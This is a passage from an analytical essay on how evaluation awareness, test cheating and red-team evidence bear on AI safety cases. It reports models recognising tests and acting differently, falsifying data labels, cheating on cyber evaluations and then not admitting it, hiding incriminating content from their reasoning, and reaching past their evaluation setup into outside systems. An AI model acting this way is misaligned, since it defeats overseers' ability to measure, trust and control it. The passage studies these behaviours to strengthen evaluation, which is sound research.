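These conclusions assume that a model behaves roughly the same under test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens this assumption. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues (2025), who showed that frontier models could distinguish records of evaluations from records resembling ordinary use. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

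Researchers can measure this awareness by asking a model to classify records or counting how often its written reasoning mentions a test. The second method produced most of the figures for Astra. In OpenAI's simulated deployment, 9.6 per cent of Astra's runs showed such awareness, compared with 2.8 per cent of Sol's and 0.76 per cent of the original conversations. Even excluding every task where either model mentioned a test, Astra had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

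OpenAI also gave a model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the imitation were perfect. This is good evidence that the simulation was realistic to the judging model, although Astra may detect different clues.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much more awareness of being tested in its own scenarios. Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high setting of reasoning effort and in 50.6 per cent at the maximum. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its tests and, given the awareness it found, did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

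A simple model shows why. Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of tests and behaves perfectly in those, and that in the rest it behaves as it would in use. The failure rate in use is then

observed rate / (1 − *a*)

If Astra recognised 41.1 per cent of the labelling tests, correcting for this would raise the observed rate from 0.17 per cent to 0.29 per cent, which is still very low. If it recognised 99 per cent of them, usually without mentioning it in its reasoning, the rate in use would be 17 per cent. The size of the correction depends almost entirely on how often Astra recognised a test without its reasoning showing it.

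The same reasoning applies when tests find no failures. If the coding assistant recognises 90 per cent of its test tasks as tests, 30,000 clean results count as only 3,000, and the upper bound on the rate of false reports rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Even the higher bound assumes that the tests it recognises are no more likely than the others to provoke a failure, but dramatic scenarios are probably both easier to recognise and more likely to provoke one.

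Awareness of being tested can also make a bad result less informative. Astra often considered whether AISI's hacking challenge was a simulation, which it was. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the 60 attacks exaggerate the danger. AISI has not established whether Astra is this selective, but it notes that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of bounds in real incidents. A model that attacks whatever it believes to be fake could therefore attack a real target by mistake.

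A single awareness rate may therefore be the wrong thing to report. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of thinking about a test affect a model's behaviour differently, and that a model is more likely to comply when it frames the test as one of capabilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

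One possible remedy is to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who altered a model's activations and made it behave more as it does in deployment. If failures become more common after such a change, the earlier clean result is less trustworthy. But the altered model isn't quite the one users will get, so its failure rate can't simply replace the original.

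Counting how often a model mentions tests in its reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. If the next model mentions tests less often, it may suspect less often that it is being tested, or it may just leave its suspicions out of its reasoning.

### When a model cheats on the test

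The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules to reach a goal. AISI had a language model read the complete record of each run in its cybersecurity evaluations and label any attempt to cheat. Staff checked this monitor against examples they had found by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

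AISI, Britain's safety institute, tested five models, and all of them tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a good deal.

When asked, the models did not reliably admit to their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

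The danger of an inflated score depends on what the developer wants to prove. Cheating makes a model look stronger than it is, so a developer trying to show that a model is too weak to carry out a cyberattack will err on the side of caution. Cheating is far worse when the developer wants to show that a model can do useful safety work. For example, a coding assistant that writes the expected outputs directly into a program will pass tests that are supposed to show it can fix bugs.

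Evaluators can read the records and throw out runs with cheating, as AISI does before publishing its capability results. AISI knows of no successful cheating in those results, but its search has an imperfect detection rate and may have missed some. Reviewing the records also takes time. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a tool that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built to search its old evaluation records for cheating.

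AISI's post also mentions a task that a setup error had made impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside, using an external service, and set off a security alert. AISI strengthened its systems in response. Its larger incident began four days after it published this account, so recognising a type of failure was not enough to prevent a related one.

### Where test results fit in a safety case

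CSET holds that red-team results are not assurance. Astra's results, for example, could support several decisions, depending on the safeguards around it. A safety case is supposed to set out the reasoning from such results to a decision.

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument that breaks the claim into parts, and evidence for each part. Suppose that a company wants to use the coding assistant and claims that no more than one task in a million will end with staff accepting code whose tests did not pass. Its own server reruns the tests after every task. The argument might look like this:

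| Supporting claim | Why it should hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misreports at most 1 task in 10,000 | The test sample resembles the company's real work | About 30,000 clean tasks drawn at random |
| The server catches at least 99 in 100 false reports | It runs the tests itself and ignores the assistant's report | Trials with planted false reports |
| The server is no worse on the projects that confuse the assistant | The two work in different ways | A red team looks for projects that fool both |
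| Staff reject the code when the server objects | They have the authority and the time | Unannounced drills |

Multiplying the first two rates gives the required one in a million. But if the server has the same time limit as the assistant and also treats a timeout as a pass, every false report from a slow project gets through, and the combined rate returns to 1 in 10,000. Random samples of each part would not easily reveal this, but a red-teamer who tries one slow project on both might find it in an afternoon.

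Red-team evidence is most valuable at such a point, because one successful attack breaks the argument and shows which part needs repair. If the red team finds nothing, the safety case should report the team's detection rate and what the team tried. The debate-based safety case by Buhl and colleagues has a similar gap between what a theorem supports and what still needs testing.

In OpenAI's results on hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks in an automated evaluation, up from 96.23 per cent for the earlier model. What that figure can support depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If real attacks were independent and no more effective than those in the test, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of success. The result might therefore support a safety claim about a system that blocks an account after ten suspicious attempts, but it would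 be poor support for one about a system that doesn't limit attempts.

Developers can sometimes avoid questions about a model's behaviour in a safety case by arguing that the model is incapable of the harm. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about cyberattacks in 2024. OpenAI can no longer make this argument for Astra, which it rates Critical, its highest level of cyber capability. Astra's safety case has to rest on the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it.

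OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, but says that the alignment evaluations make it confident in releasing the model anyway. Those evaluations are weaker evidence when the model recognizes that it is being tested, and OpenAI detects this recognition largely by reading the same reasoning. If a model reveals less in its reasoning, both the monitoring and the evaluations therefore become less reliable. In a 9 September update to the system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

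The argument for using red teaming as one layer among several is strong as long as the other layers are working. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI recommends overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, assuming that any one of them may fail. OpenAI had several such controls in July, but they were not running on the evaluations that needed them. A safety case for those evaluations would have had to state which controls were on, and a reviewer could have asked why the monitor was off.

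In September 2026, OpenAI proposed writing safety cases before training models. The July incident is a good argument for this, because the research model was never going to reach a release review and its agents had begun leaving one another messages during training in May. A safety case written that early can't use red-team results for the new model, which doesn't exist yet. It would have to rely on tests of earlier models, attacks on the environment where the new model will run, and conditions for stopping. One such condition is OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
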